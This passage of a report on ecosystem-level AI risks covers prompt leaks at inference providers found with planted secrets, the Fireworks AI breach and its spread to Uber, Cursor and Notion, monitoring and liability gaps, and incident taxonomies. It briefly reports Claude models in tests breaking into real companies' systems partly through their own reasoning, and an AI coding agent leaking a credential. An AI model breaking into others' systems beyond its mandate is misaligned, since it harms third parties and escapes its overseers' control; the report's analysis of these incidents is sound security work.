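The workplace chat is harder to interpret. Somebody posted one of the secret links on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and within two minutes people had opened it on three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it must have had a stored copy. Dragos concluded that this was a copy of the full prompt, but a security log containing only the link would also explain the post. The incident is therefore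 good evidence that the link was stored, but weaker evidence that anyone kept the rest of the prompt.

#### OpenRouter's response

OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (November 22, 2026) that it had removed three providers from its platform and notified all customers who might be affected. It also withdrew zero data retention (ZDR) status from 125 endpoints, which are providers' entry points for particular models. OpenRouter said the findings did not show any breach of its own systems.

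OpenRouter removed some of the 125 endpoints only as a precaution, so not all of them are proven violations. It's also unclear whether the three providers it removed are the same three that attackers had breached. Neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has named them, and according to KBY Technologies, neither has explained how the two groups are related. The two groups could therefore include three to six providers in total.

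OpenRouter is adapting Dragos's method to run such tests continuously. It is also checking network routes for providers that pass requests to someone else, and it wants assurances and validation before restoring an endpoint's ZDR status. These plans would turn a single study into ongoing monitoring, but only of the providers OpenRouter uses.

OpenRouter's page links to notices from the providers Novita, Phala and Together AI. Together AI's *Security event* (2026) concerns some prompts that customers sent in June and July. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) dates most of them to four days between June 24 and July 14. The company had kept samples for testing, and an AI coding agent accidentally published a credential that gave access to them. An intruder downloaded the samples, which included five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted.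 Together AI published its notice 130 days after July 14, on November 21.

#### What the study could not measure

Three breaches is a minimum, because Dragos could detect a thief only if the thief used a planted secret. Someone who only searched prompts for business plans or medical details would have gone undetected. The study also cannot show what share of real customers' prompts leaked, because nobody knows how closely the test prompts matched ordinary traffic in volume, timing and choice of provider.

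Outsiders cannot repeat most of the analysis while the breached providers remain unnamed. Dragos also has a commercial interest in customers worrying about hidden intruders, since it sells network monitoring, threat detection and incident response.

The main findings still look credible because other companies have confirmed parts of them against their own interests. OpenRouter dropped three suppliers, and MiniMax admitted that its systems had opened links from ZDR requests. The link visits are better confirmed than the break-ins, whose details come mainly from Dragos.

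### What existing monitoring covers

Several kinds of monitoring already exist, but each would have had trouble finding the three breaches.

| Source of information | What it covers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A company's own logs | Activity on its own systems | Activity at its suppliers and their suppliers |
| Incident databases | Mostly events that reach the news | Harm that nobody has noticed or made public |
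| Transparency reports and notices | What a company chooses to publish | Companies that publish nothing |
| Component inventories | Software, models and data in a product | Outside services that handle a request |
| Legal reporting duties | Serious incidents that a company knows about | Unknown incidents and those below the threshold |

A company's own logs can work well for monitoring its own systems. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (November 9, 2026) describes an intrusion that the inference provider identified and contained. The intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang, open-source software for running models. NEAR AI could report that the intruder had downloaded account details for about 100 users and reached 18 AI agents on an older system, and that logs had exposed two customers' access keys.

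NEAR AI was less certain about the requests passing through the affected server. It reported that the intruder could have observed them on November 8, including some in a confidential mode, but not whether the intruder had done so. It also could not tell from its logs whether anyone had used the same flaw against other companies that run SGLang. Those companies would have to compare records to find out.

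#### Incident databases and public notices

Incident databases collect events from many companies, so they could reveal patterns that no single company sees. The AIAAIC collection has more than 2,200 incidents, which Golpayegani and colleagues describe as covered by the media. It therefore cannot include a theft that neither the victim nor a journalist knows about. Nobody can calculate what share of all AI incidents the collection represents, because nobody can count the unreported ones.

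Databases also differ in what they record. Golpayegani and colleagues describe a labelling scheme for the AI Incident Database that covers a system's goals, technologies and technical causes of failure. Georgetown's harm framework separates actual harm from harm that could reasonably have followed, which is useful when a prompt has been stolen but not yet exploited. The AI Vulnerability Database sorts risks into security, ethics and performance. Its machine-readable format makes records easier to exchange, while most risk taxonomies exist only as text in research papers. If two databases use different labels and don't name the supplier, a search may not reveal that their entries concern the same fault.

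Companies also publish transparency reports about their practices and notices about particular incidents. These can contain details that journalists would never obtain, such as the dates when Together AI's leaked samples were collected. But OpenRouter notes that some affected providers have published nothing. A customer who reads only public notices might conclude that those providers were safer, when they may just have been less open.

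#### Component inventories

A component inventory lists the software, models and data in a product. When someone discovers a bad component, a company can check its inventory instead of searching every computer. For example, a company with an accurate inventory could have quickly found any copies of the malicious LiteLLM release.

An inventory would be much less useful for the leaks that Dragos found. A pharmacy could correctly list its chatbot, gateway and model without knowing that the gateway sent some requests to an unknown reseller. An inventory usually describes what a company has installed, but the route can change from one request to the next. The inventory would also need a current list of outside services, which the gateway's operator would have to supply honestly.

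#### Reporting duties

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the European AI Office. Providers of high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring, must also report serious incidents, generally within 15 days of becoming aware of them. The Act also provides for a public database of high-risk systems, but it doesn't log their failures.

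Golpayegani and colleagues note that not all of the Act's obligations were in force as of July 2026. The full set of harmonised standards, which should give companies detailed ways to comply, had also missed its deadline. Until those standards arrive, two companies trying to follow the same article may keep different records.

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face showed that an incident can affect another company and still fall below the reporting threshold. The state's first yearly summary is not due until 2027, so there is no official public count of reported incidents yet.

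All these deadlines start only when somebody discovers the incident. The three breached providers did not know about the breaches, so no deadline would have started. The duties also focus on model developers and high-risk systems, whereas an inference provider may run only other companies' models. Data-breach laws may apply if stolen prompts contain personal information, but they too depend on a company learning of the theft.

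### What shared reporting and planted markers could add

Poor visibility results partly from how companies organise their records, so companies can improve it. In the example of the 100 lenders, each lender would only have to share its monthly number of complaints, not applicants' names or incomes. The lenders would have to agree on what counts as a complaint and start reporting before a fault occurs, so that they have a baseline.

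Testers can use planted markers on companies that refuse to share anything, and the markers contain no real customer's data. But a test may need many markers. If a thief copies one request in 10,000 at random, there is only about a 10% chance that the thief copies any of a tester's 1,000 marked prompts. With 30,000 prompts, the chance rises to about 95%. Even then, a copied marker raises an alarm only if the thief uses the secret in it, so a test without an alarm is weak evidence that a provider is safe.

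Tests may become less effective when repeated. A thief who has read about the Dragos study may avoid trying stolen keys, and a provider that recognises test prompts could handle them more carefully than ordinary ones. Testers can vary the prompts, but realistic tests are more expensive, partly because of the computing they use.

Sharing records creates larger privacy problems. A central collection of prompts from many companies would attract thieves, and it might hold data that customers had asked providers not to keep. Security and privacy conflicted in MiniMax's monitoring system, which the company said was for security but which collected links from requests marked for zero data retention (ZDR). Companies could share counts or digital fingerprints instead of text, but fingerprints match only exact copies, and counts don't show which customer to warn.

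Companies also have commercial reasons to withhold information that would help others monitor these risks. A reseller's business may depend on customers not knowing where it buys cheap computing, and an inference provider may not want competitors to know how much traffic it handles. A provider that admits a breach may lose customers to one that has not looked for intruders. Confidential reports to a trusted organisation would reduce the risk of losing customers, and that organisation could notice when several companies described the same problem. Customers would still need to know which provider had leaked their prompts to decide which passwords and keys to replace.

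## Why ecosystem-level risks are harder to attribute

Attributing a harm means establishing which component failed, who acted, and who is legally answerable. One of these questions can have a clear answer while the others stay open. For example, a customer may know which provider leaked a prompt but not who took it or who should pay for the damage.

### Component, actor and legal answerability

Anthropic knew in July which Claude models had entered real companies' systems during tests, but it did not conclude until September that the models' own reasoning was at fault as well as the misconfigured test environment. Dragos had the opposite problem in its study of inference providers. It traced a stolen key to one prompt and one route, but this did not identify the thief.

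A contract can determine who pays before anyone knows what failed or who acted. For example, the owner of a stolen access key normally owes the provider for the computing used, regardless of who took the key or where it leaked. But legal responsibility can also be the last question to be settled. In the hypothetical pharmacy case, everyone might agree that a copying error put the dose beside the wrong medicine and that nobody intended harm, but the data supplier, the developer and the pharmacy could still argue for years over who owes the customer compensation.

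Each question also needs different evidence. Finding a faulty component takes logs and files, identifying an attacker may take a police investigation, and deciding who is legally responsible depends on contracts and statutes.

### The Fireworks breach

Intruders breached the inference provider Fireworks AI twice in October 2026. Its customers Uber, Cursor and Notion also had incidents that autumn. In *Fireworks AI Breach*, David (2026) compares the companies' statements and finds that each company traces its incident to Fireworks.

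Fireworks discovered on October 6 that somebody was using its internal credentials. It first reported that the intruder had reached keys that some customers had stored for evaluation jobs, but that it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets or requests. A month later, after an investigation with Unit 42, Fireworks reported that the intruders had also reached billing information and, for a limited number of accounts, datasets and incomplete model weights. It also disclosed a second intrusion, through a cloud provider, on October 24. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) reports that Fireworks detected that intrusion the same day and saw no successful attack on its customer-facing systems after October 25.

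#### Uber

Attackers used stolen credentials belonging to Uber's provider to enter a cloud storage area that Uber had created for the provider's work, and copied information from images of driver's licences. CyberSec24's *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver’s License Records* (2026) reports that Uber's security systems raised no alert because the credentials were valid. The provider told Uber about the theft on October 9, and Deccan Chronicle's *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen In Data Breach* (2026), a Reuters story, says that investigators established on October 13 that somebody had used the credentials to access Uber's data.

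As David notes, Uber's regulatory filings date the access to October 7. Fireworks had found the misuse and begun to contain it a day earlier. Uber could examine the storage area and work out whose licences were in it, but it could not have known that another company had lost a password.

#### Cursor

Cursor makes a coding tool and runs a marketplace for extensions to it. On October 29 it discovered that the marketplace had been supplying a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension for about 11 hours. Cursor's *Security notice*, published that day, gave the exact times, described what the extension did and put the number of affected users at no more than 5,000, but it did not explain how the attacker had got in.

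The explanation came in November. According to Rojas (2026), in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*, and CyberSec24's *Malicious Claude Code Extension Hit Up to 5,000 Cursor Users* (2026), the attack had several steps:

1. The attacker obtained an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks.
2. The key opened a storage area, for reading only, that held old records of coding agents' work, mostly from 2025.
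3. Some of those records contained credentials that nobody had removed.
4. The attacker used them to reach Cursor's internal services, and a credential stolen there gave access to the server that supplied the marketplace.

The extension carried Anthropic's name, but Anthropic's systems had nothing to do with the failure. One could reasonably blame any of several components, including the place where Fireworks kept the key, the records that still contained credentials, and the marketplace server. Fixing any of them would probably have stopped the attack. The key itself must have looked fairly harmless, since nobody could use it to change a file.

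The attack also had two groups of victims. The first was the people who installed the extension, although errors in the malicious code and missing administrator rights kept the attacker from logging in to most of their computers. The second was the people whose coding records the attacker could read, fewer than 0.05% of Cursor's users. An incident record that listed only the 5,000 figure would leave out this second group.

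#### Notion

Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, relied on Fireworks, a company that held some of its data, to tell it what intruders had taken. According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), Fireworks reported on November 2 that intruders had accessed a small dataset, which Notion found to contain only artificial test data. Notion disconnected its systems the next morning and deleted all its data at Fireworks the day after. On November 6, Fireworks warned that the intruders might also have accessed customer data, and two days later it handed over the final affected dataset, which contained customers' conversations with Notion's AI.

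Notion's first finding was therefore correct for the data Fireworks had identified, but it did not cover the whole breach. Deleting the remaining data was a sensible precaution, but it may also have removed material Notion could have used to check Fireworks' account.

Notion calls most of the conversations "unattributable", meaning they had no label showing who wrote them or which workspace they came from. Notion still contacted the affected customers, presumably after matching the text with its own records. The missing labels protect people less if they typed their names or passwords into the chat. According to *Notion Breach Fallout* (Gonzales, 2026), Notion later disclosed that keys to third-party services had been exposed.

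The two companies' accounts are hard to reconcile. *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Fireworks had promised Notion by contract to keep no data, but that Notion found "data was retained from the Fireworks endpoints that we used". According to 杨's summary of Fireworks' update, the company found no evidence that prompts or outputs from its inference service had leaked. Both statements could be true if the intruders copied stored datasets and never intercepted live requests, but that would not explain why the conversations were in storage.

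#### What remains open

| Company | What it could see | What it needed others to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | Misuse of its own credentials and machines | What intruders did with customers' keys elsewhere |
| Uber | The storage area and the people whose data it held | That somebody had stolen its provider's credentials |
| Cursor | The malicious extension and activity on its own services | How the key it had issued to Fireworks leaked |
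| Notion | Which data it had sent to Fireworks | Which data Fireworks had kept, and which the intruders reached |

Three companies named the same supplier, which is good evidence of where the trouble came from but weaker evidence of a single attack. David notes that none of the public statements confirms a single attack. Attackers reached Uber's data on October 7, so the second intrusion at Fireworks, on October 24, cannot have caused that breach. Either intrusion could have caused the losses at Cursor and Notion. Fireworks has not explained how its internal credentials first leaked.

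It is also uncertain who was responsible. Fireworks blames what Greig describes as a well-known criminal group with financial motives that resells stolen access to AI models. That motive explains the theft of AI keys better than the photographs of driving licences or the attempt to control programmers' computers. The group may have had several aims or sold some of the credentials to other criminals.

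Notion can base a claim for compensation on a broken contractual promise. The people who wrote the conversations have an agreement with Notion but probably none with Fireworks, and many of Uber's drivers may never have heard of Fireworks. Fireworks could argue that it did not decide to put driver's licences in the storage area or leave credentials in Cursor's records. Oversight Institute's *Uber Breach Reveals Third-Party Cloud Security Risks* reports that Uber's own cloud security team managed the storage, which would support that argument.

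### A harm with no single event

NIST also counts effects on labour markets as ecosystem-level risks. These are harder to attribute than the break-in the Fireworks investigators examined, because there is no identifiable first day, damaged file or intruder. A graduate who finds no job may have lost out to AI, to high interest rates or to a better candidate, and the employer may not know which mattered most.

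Researchers therefore compare groups. They estimate how exposed each occupation is, meaning how much of its work AI could do, and look for differences between more and less exposed jobs. Three results from 2026 seem to disagree:

- In the United States, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers.
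- In France, the Banque de France (October 2026), in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Total headcount showed no discernible fall.
- In Canada, Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026).

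The American comparison makes some explanations less likely, such as a recession that hurt all young workers equally, since that would not leave a gap between them. A cause that mainly affected the exposed occupations could still explain the gap, for example if software companies had hired too many people during the pandemic and then stopped.

A gap also doesn't show how many people are out of work. Suppose exposed and unexposed jobs each employ 100 young people, and ten of them move from exposed jobs to unexposed ones. Exposed jobs now employ 90 and unexposed jobs employ 110, an 18% gap, although everyone still has a job. The move could still hurt those ten if their new jobs pay less.

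The French study adds evidence from timing, since its comparison starts around the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. This evidence is not decisive, because interest rates were also rising in those months. The difference between hiring and headcount may reflect how slowly a workforce changes. If a company with 1,000 employees normally replaces the 100 who leave each year but hires only 80 one year, hiring falls by 20% but headcount by only 2%. If fewer people leave in a weak job market, headcount may not fall at all.

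The Canadian result is the best evidence that something other than AI is reducing youth hiring, because AI is unlikely to directly reduce hiring for jobs it can barely do. But AI could still have an additional effect in exposed jobs. If hiring fell by 8% in unexposed jobs and 12% in exposed ones, AI might account for the extra four points, and another cause would have to explain the rest. The three findings could therefore all be correct, especially as they measure different things in different countries.

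Records of which employers adopted AI, and when, would allow a better comparison than exposure scores do. Employers that adopt early may differ in other ways, so an experiment that introduced AI in randomly chosen offices would be better still. It would measure AI's effect in those offices but not on the wider job market, and it would not show which developer's model was responsible. Thousands of employers would each have made their own lawful decision, so someone whom none of them hired would have nobody obvious to sue.

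### Accountability among many organisations

Accountability is broader than liability, which concerns who has to compensate whom. In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) treat accountability as a relationship in which an actor must answer to a forum, such as a court, regulator or affected person. They call liability without accountability "punishment without proof". For example, a company can meet its liability by paying a settlement without explaining anything, so other companies using the same component learn nothing from the case.

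A review of 122 studies and 12 legal and standards documents finds that deployments routinely lack a named person or organisation accountable for the system, a record of how it produced an output, and a set procedure for correcting mistakes. Harms are also hard to attribute partly because the system keeps changing. A provider may update the weights and a deployer may change the documents the model draws on, so the version that caused a harm may no longer exist when somebody investigates.

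The LAAF framework divides the problem into four layers: the origin of the model and data, the logic of the application, human oversight, and governance and redress. In one example, a hospital's software checks a model's answer against medical guidelines and finds support for three of its four claims, a score of 0.75. With a threshold of 0.85, the software sends the answer to a person for review, but if somebody had lowered the threshold to 0.7 to save time, the answer would have skipped review. LAAF assigns that choice to the application layer and requires a record of the reasons, so an investigator could find out who made it and why.

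Chaturvedi and colleagues describe the framework as a synthesis of existing evidence and have not validated it in practice. They also found that few of the mechanisms in the literature have been tested empirically.

In *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, Percy and d’Avila Garcez (2026) describe an older approach in which the team that built an application answered for it. They consider this inadequate now that applications depend on models their builders don't control. They propose making each layer of the supply chain accountable for its own contribution. Suppliers would pass assurances down the chain through documents, certificates and contracts, independent auditors would check the claims, and everyone would keep monitoring for harm after release.

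The Fireworks breach shows a weakness in the part about assurances. Fireworks had assured Notion by contract that it would keep no data, and if Notion had passed that assurance on to its own customers, it would only have misled them too. Independent auditors might have caught the mistake if they had examined storage as well as paperwork.

Harm is harder to attribute when it comes from a combination of acceptable parts. Issuing a read-only key and keeping old records are both ordinary practices. If Cursor's staff and Fireworks each answered only for their own piece, nobody would have had to ask what a thief could do with both. Percy and Garcez partly address this by having every layer monitor outcomes, but somebody still has to be responsible for combining what the layers find.

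Adding a human reviewer can also assign responsibility to the wrong person. Percy and Garcez describe a therapist who supervises several chatbots and takes over when one produces an output on a list of warning signs. The therapist may see too little of each conversation to step in usefully, but still takes the blame when something goes wrong.

### Three legal answers

#### Duties in the EU AI Act

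The EU's AI Act assigns duties to companies by role. Developers of general-purpose models must give technical information to the companies that build on them. A company that supplies a component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and access the provider needs. A deployer of a high-risk system must follow the system's instructions, arrange human oversight and keep the logs it controls. A company that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one takes on the provider's duties.

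These rules make attribution easier because they create records and identify whom to ask for them, but they leave large gaps. A notes app or a coding tool is not normally a high-risk system, so most of these duties would not have applied to the services that Notion and Cursor bought from Fireworks. The Act also doesn't give an injured person a right to compensation. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive but withdrew it in 2025.

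#### The EU Product Liability Directive

The new EU Product Liability Directive governs compensation for harm from defective products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely. Courts can also order companies to disclose evidence.

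Under the Directive, the manufacturer of a defective component can be liable alongside the manufacturer of the whole product, and the victim can claim the full amount from either. In the pharmacy case, the customer might sue the company that sells the chatbot under its own name and leave that company to recover money from the model's developer. The customer would not have to prove which company in the chain made the mistake, but the companies would still have to settle that between themselves.

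One uncertainty is whether a wrong answer counts as a defect. The Directive's introductory text says that information is not a product, so a chatbot's maker could argue that a wrong dose is merely bad information. The customer would reply that software meant to give safe doses is defective if it doesn't. The customer's argument seems stronger for a tool sold for medical advice than for a general chatbot.

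Only individuals can claim under the Directive, and only for certain kinds of damage, such as injury, damage to private property and the destruction of personal files. As companies, Cursor and Notion could not use it to recover their costs from Fireworks. Uber's drivers would also struggle, because a thief who copies a licence does not destroy data or injure anyone. They might have a claim under data protection law instead.

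#### The SAFE AI Act draft

In the United States, the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes it as a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Even if Congress passed it, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

The proposal closely fits the summer's test incidents. If a model breaks into a stranger's systems, the victim would have a claim against the developer without having to prove whether the model, its instructions or a contractor's misconfiguration was to blame. The proposal fits the Fireworks breach poorly, because people using stolen credentials reportedly carried it out.

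| Harm | Product Liability Directive | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| A pharmacy's customer takes a wrong dose | Covers the injury, if the wrong answer is a defect | Unclear whether an answer is an action |
| Thieves copy driver's licences | Theft of data alone is not covered | No model acted |
| A model in a test breaks into a company | Companies cannot claim | Closest fit |
| A graduate finds no job | Not covered | Not covered |

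### Suppliers or deployers

The argument for placing responsibility upstream, with developers and other suppliers, is that they know more about their systems and can fix faults for less money. Deployers can't inspect a private model or a provider's storage. If 10,000 deployers each spent €1,000 testing the same model for the same fault, the total would be €10 million, and the developer might be able to repair it for everyone for much less. Percy and Garcez argue that where the main risks are in infrastructure, licences for suppliers, certificates for models and incident reporting should play a larger role than audits of the companies that buy access. A map of supply-chain links like the one by Cen and colleagues could help a victim find the relevant supplier, if the link is public.

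Deployers, however, know what they use a model for. A developer can't foresee every deployment, such as one in a pharmacy. If it had to pay for every misuse, it might refuse useful customers or charge all customers more. Deployers also decide how much damage a supplier's failure can do. David advises companies to limit what each supplier's key can access and where it can be used from, to send suppliers as little data as possible, and to practise cutting them off quickly. Cursor could have removed the credentials from its records before sharing those records, and was better placed to do so than anyone at Fireworks.

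The Fireworks breach partly supports each argument because the keys leaked upstream, but much of the damage depended on what customers had made accessible with them. For an injured person, it is probably best to claim from the company they dealt with and let that company recover the suppliers' share from them. The Product Liability Directive does something similar for physical injuries. This approach is harsh on a small deployer whose supplier has gone bankrupt, so insurance would matter.

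Attribution also depends on whether deployers can prove what their suppliers did. Notion learned the extent of its breach from a dataset that Fireworks chose and handed over. The Directive's disclosure rules are for injured people who go to court, so a company that may want its supplier's logs after a breach should ask for the right to see them in the contract.

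## How taxonomies perform on real incidents

Taxonomies are supposed to make records from different companies comparable. That works only if different people classify the same event the same way and the categories preserve the facts a later investigator will need. The LiteLLM compromise of October 2026 is a useful test because its main facts are public, from the key that nobody cancelled in May to the malicious release.

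### One incident in five schemes

| Scheme | Placement that follows from the written rules | Placement that needs judgement | What the record leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's Generative AI Profile | Information security | Value chain and component integration | The victims |
| *The AI risk repository*, causes | Entity: human | Intent: intentional; timing: after deployment | The victims, the channel and the later spread |
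| *The AI risk repository*, domains | Security weaknesses and attacks | None | The victims and the later spread |
| Chen and colleagues | None | Misuse, as an attack on security and privacy | The victims, the channel and the later spread |
| Cisco's supply-chain list | Dependency and distribution compromise; operational and runtime threats | None | The victims and the use of stolen logins elsewhere |

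NIST's definition of information security covers attacks that alter code, so the LiteLLM attack clearly fits under that heading. Whether it also fits under the value chain heading depends on what counts as properly checking a supplier. A company that installed the new release automatically had not checked it, but may have had good reasons to trust LiteLLM. An assessor who uses both headings records the attack and the channel it came through, and can show how far it spread by marking the scope as ecosystem-level.

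The MIT repository's rule for intent is harder to apply. It defines an intentional risk as the expected outcome of pursuing a goal, which fits the attack but not the forgotten key. Slattery and colleagues put anything that fits two values under "other". Someone who considers only the October attack would therefore choose "intentional", but including the key exposed in May would change the answer to "other". Timing is also uncertain, because the rule refers to a trained and deployed AI model and LiteLLM is a gateway without a model of its own. "After deployment" seems the better choice, since the gateway was already in general use.

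The entity is easier to code for the LiteLLM incident than for the same risk in the abstract. Slattery and colleagues code the entity as "other" for the general warning that software tools could threaten a language model, because either a person or an AI might exploit the tools. In the LiteLLM case, people left the key active, and the attacker was presumably also a person.

The MIT repository's domains can overlap, but its coders put each risk only in the most relevant one. The LiteLLM attack belongs under security, which explicitly includes software development tools. But the attacker also apparently planned to run AI models on stolen accounts, which could count as fraud, and a single domain label would omit that.

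Chen and colleagues classify tampering with published model files as misuse, and placing the LiteLLM incident in that category extends their rule to ordinary software. Cisco's list describes the attack channel best, with threat types for malicious packages and compromised release systems. But its groups overlap, so the incident belongs in two of them and would be counted twice in a total across groups.

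Adding a field for victims would not capture the later spread. A company whose login the malware stole might record a data theft, while the owner of the cloud account might record an unexplained bill. Somebody would have to link the two records, and none of the five schemes has a rule for doing that.

### Developers, researchers and the news

Rao and colleagues compared risks named by developers, risks named by researchers and harms reported in the news. They took the developers' risks from model cards, the descriptions that accompany published models. In July 2024 they collected 461,181 model cards from Hugging Face and searched for sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse and similar topics. Only 64,116 cards (14%) had such a section, and about 85% of those contained nothing of substance, usually because the developer had not filled in the standard template. The other 9,668 cards mentioned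 risks 37,401 times, with much repetition.

For risks identified by researchers, Rao and colleagues used the 967 then in the MIT repository. For actual harms, they used 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports, as of January 2025. The language model GPT-4o extracted risks from the model cards and sorted them and the incidents into the seven MIT domains. It classified each item three times, and Rao and colleagues kept the categories it assigned at least twice.

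| Domain | Named by developers | Named by researchers | Harms in incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity, plus AI system safety and failures | 81% | About 40% | 51% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Human-computer interaction | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

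The top row combines two domains, discrimination and toxicity (44% of developers' mentions and 27% of incidents) and system safety and failures (37% and 24%). Developers therefore concentrated on problems that account for about half of recorded incidents. Malicious use and misinformation together made up 35% of incidents, but 23% of the risks researchers listed and 14% of developers' mentions. Rao and colleagues call this a blind spot among experts.

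The shares alone don't establish a blind spot, because a taxonomy needs only one heading for fraud, while an incident database adds an entry for each reported case. If fraud is one of a taxonomy's ten risks and accounts for 30 of 100 incidents, the shares are 10% and 30%, even though the taxonomy covers fraud. The wording of the model cards is better evidence. One card for a video model warns only that the model "outputs realistic faces", which wouldn't help a reader work out who might misuse the faces or how to prevent it.

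Model cards may also have become less useful as their number grew. The share with a section on risks fell from 17% in an October 2022 snapshot to 14% in 2024. Rao and colleagues suspect that developers who modify an existing model often reuse its risk section. If so, that section may not cover problems the modification introduced. Privacy and security risks increased sixfold among the distinct risks in the cards, but still made up only 3%.

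Developers' own losses are hard to find in these figures. Researchers gave leaks of sensitive information and attacks on AI systems a weight of 6% each. Leaks made up 7% of the 869 incidents, but attacks made up only 1%, or about nine incidents. The LiteLLM compromise would be classed as an attack.

### Why incident records favour visible harm

The count of nine incidents does not show that attacks on AI systems are rare, because the database depends on news coverage. Contributors submit news reports and volunteer editors review them, so an event can be added only after it has been reported as a story about AI. Some events are easy to report this way. In one incident in the database, a warehouse robot ruptured a can of bear spray and injured workers, so there were witnesses and a machine was the obvious cause.

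A stolen access key has none of these. Even if journalists cover the theft, they may treat it as an ordinary software crime, and nobody may think to submit it to an AI database. Slow harms to society are under-recorded because, as Rao and colleagues note, they take longer to appear and are harder to trace, so journalists report them less often.

Counting by incident also gives extra weight to harms to individuals. The database groups all reports about an event into one incident, so its 4,406 reports make up only 869 incidents. The malicious LiteLLM release, which was downloaded tens of thousands of times, would therefore count as one incident, the same as a fake video that cheated one person. Any later thefts could count as separate incidents, but only if the victims reported them.

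A database could correct part of this by recording the number of affected people and organisations, with "unknown" as a permitted answer.

### What the MIT repository and governance documents cover

In the March 2026 edition of the MIT repository, roughly 920 of 1,480 coded risks (62%) arise after deployment, and roughly 190 (13%) arise before it. Most of the source documents, 46 of 74, include at least one risk from before deployment, but they list few such risks.

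The most common combination of causes, at 18%, is a person acting intentionally after deployment. The next most common, at 14%, is an AI system causing unintentional harm after deployment. The LiteLLM incident would fall into the first group if the person classifying it treated it simply as an attack. That group also includes election disinformation and romance scams, so someone looking for supply-chain attacks would have to search it by hand.

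For domains, Slattery and colleagues emphasise how many documents cover each one. More than 75% of documents cover AI system safety and failures, and more than 75% cover socioeconomic and environmental harm. Only 7% cover risks from several AI systems interacting, and 3% cover the welfare of AI systems. A document counts as covering a domain whether it includes one relevant risk or thirty, so these percentages are not shares of all risks.

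Older figures also circulate. The researchers' column in the table above comes from the 967-risk edition, and FM magazine's *Research uncovers 'critical' knowledge gaps in AI governance* describes an even earlier one, with more than 700 risks. The count has grown since then because more documents were added, so the growth is not evidence that AI has become more dangerous.

#### More than 1,000 governance documents

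Researchers at MIT, working with CSET at Georgetown, have also used the repository's domains to examine laws and standards. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (April 2026) announces an expanded map of more than 1,000 documents from AGORA, an archive of laws, regulations, standards and similar texts about AI. A language model rated how well each document covered each of the 24 subdomains.

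The MIT AI Risk Initiative lists the subdomains that the most and fewest documents covered:

| Most covered | Least covered |
|---|---|
| Security weaknesses and attacks | AI welfare and rights |
| Governance failure | Multi-agent risks |
| Lack of capability or robustness | Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort |
| Loss of privacy | Concentration of power |
| Lack of transparency | Environmental harm |

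Security is near the top of this ranking, although attacks made up only 1% of the incidents that Rao and colleagues examined. Lawmakers may be responding to a danger that AI incident databases rarely record, or they may be repeating familiar cybersecurity requirements. The ranking doesn't show which explanation is right. It also doesn't show how many documents deal with outside software, because the subdomain combines attacks on models, development tools and hardware.

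The researchers also divided the documents' content into six stages, from planning to operation. They found that the documents mention risks most often in connection with deployment, operation and monitoring, and less often in connection with data collection and processing. They interpret this as a preference for controls late in a system's life. The repository also emphasizes harm after deployment, although the two collections contain different kinds of document.

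The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* is limited to a snapshot from March 23, 2026. Many of its documents are proposals that never became law, and most come from the United States. A systematic validation study is still under way. The language model also tends to overstate coverage where a text contains general language about governance. This makes the high rank of "governance failure" especially doubtful, because documents about regulation almost always contain such language.

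The map also cannot show gaps in the taxonomy it is based on. The taxonomy has no subdomain for overheated data centres, for example, so the map would look the same whether every document addressed such failures or none did.

### How often coders agree

Two people who code LiteLLM's intent differently may both be following the rules, but their choices will change any count of intentional incidents. Published measures of how often people agree when classifying AI risks seem scarce. A single reviewer coded each risk in the MIT repository and discussed some cases with the team. Slattery and colleagues measured agreement on which documents to include, which is an easier decision than choosing among 24 subdomains. In a trial, two people agreed on 21 of 23 documents.

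Rao and colleagues report higher agreement than most, but they compare a language model with people. GPT-4o chose the same category as a human for 84% of 50 risks and matched the repository's existing labels 83% of the time. Because the first test covered only 50 risks, the true rate there could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 92%.

Some of this agreement would also occur by chance. If two coders picked categories at random, but in the proportions that developers' mentions had, they would agree about 34% of the time. This comes from squaring each category's share and adding the results, and most of it comes from the two largest: 0.44² + 0.37² is already about 0.33. A common measure called Cohen's kappa removes the agreement expected by chance:

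(0.84 − 0.34) ÷ (1 − 0.34) ≈ 0.76

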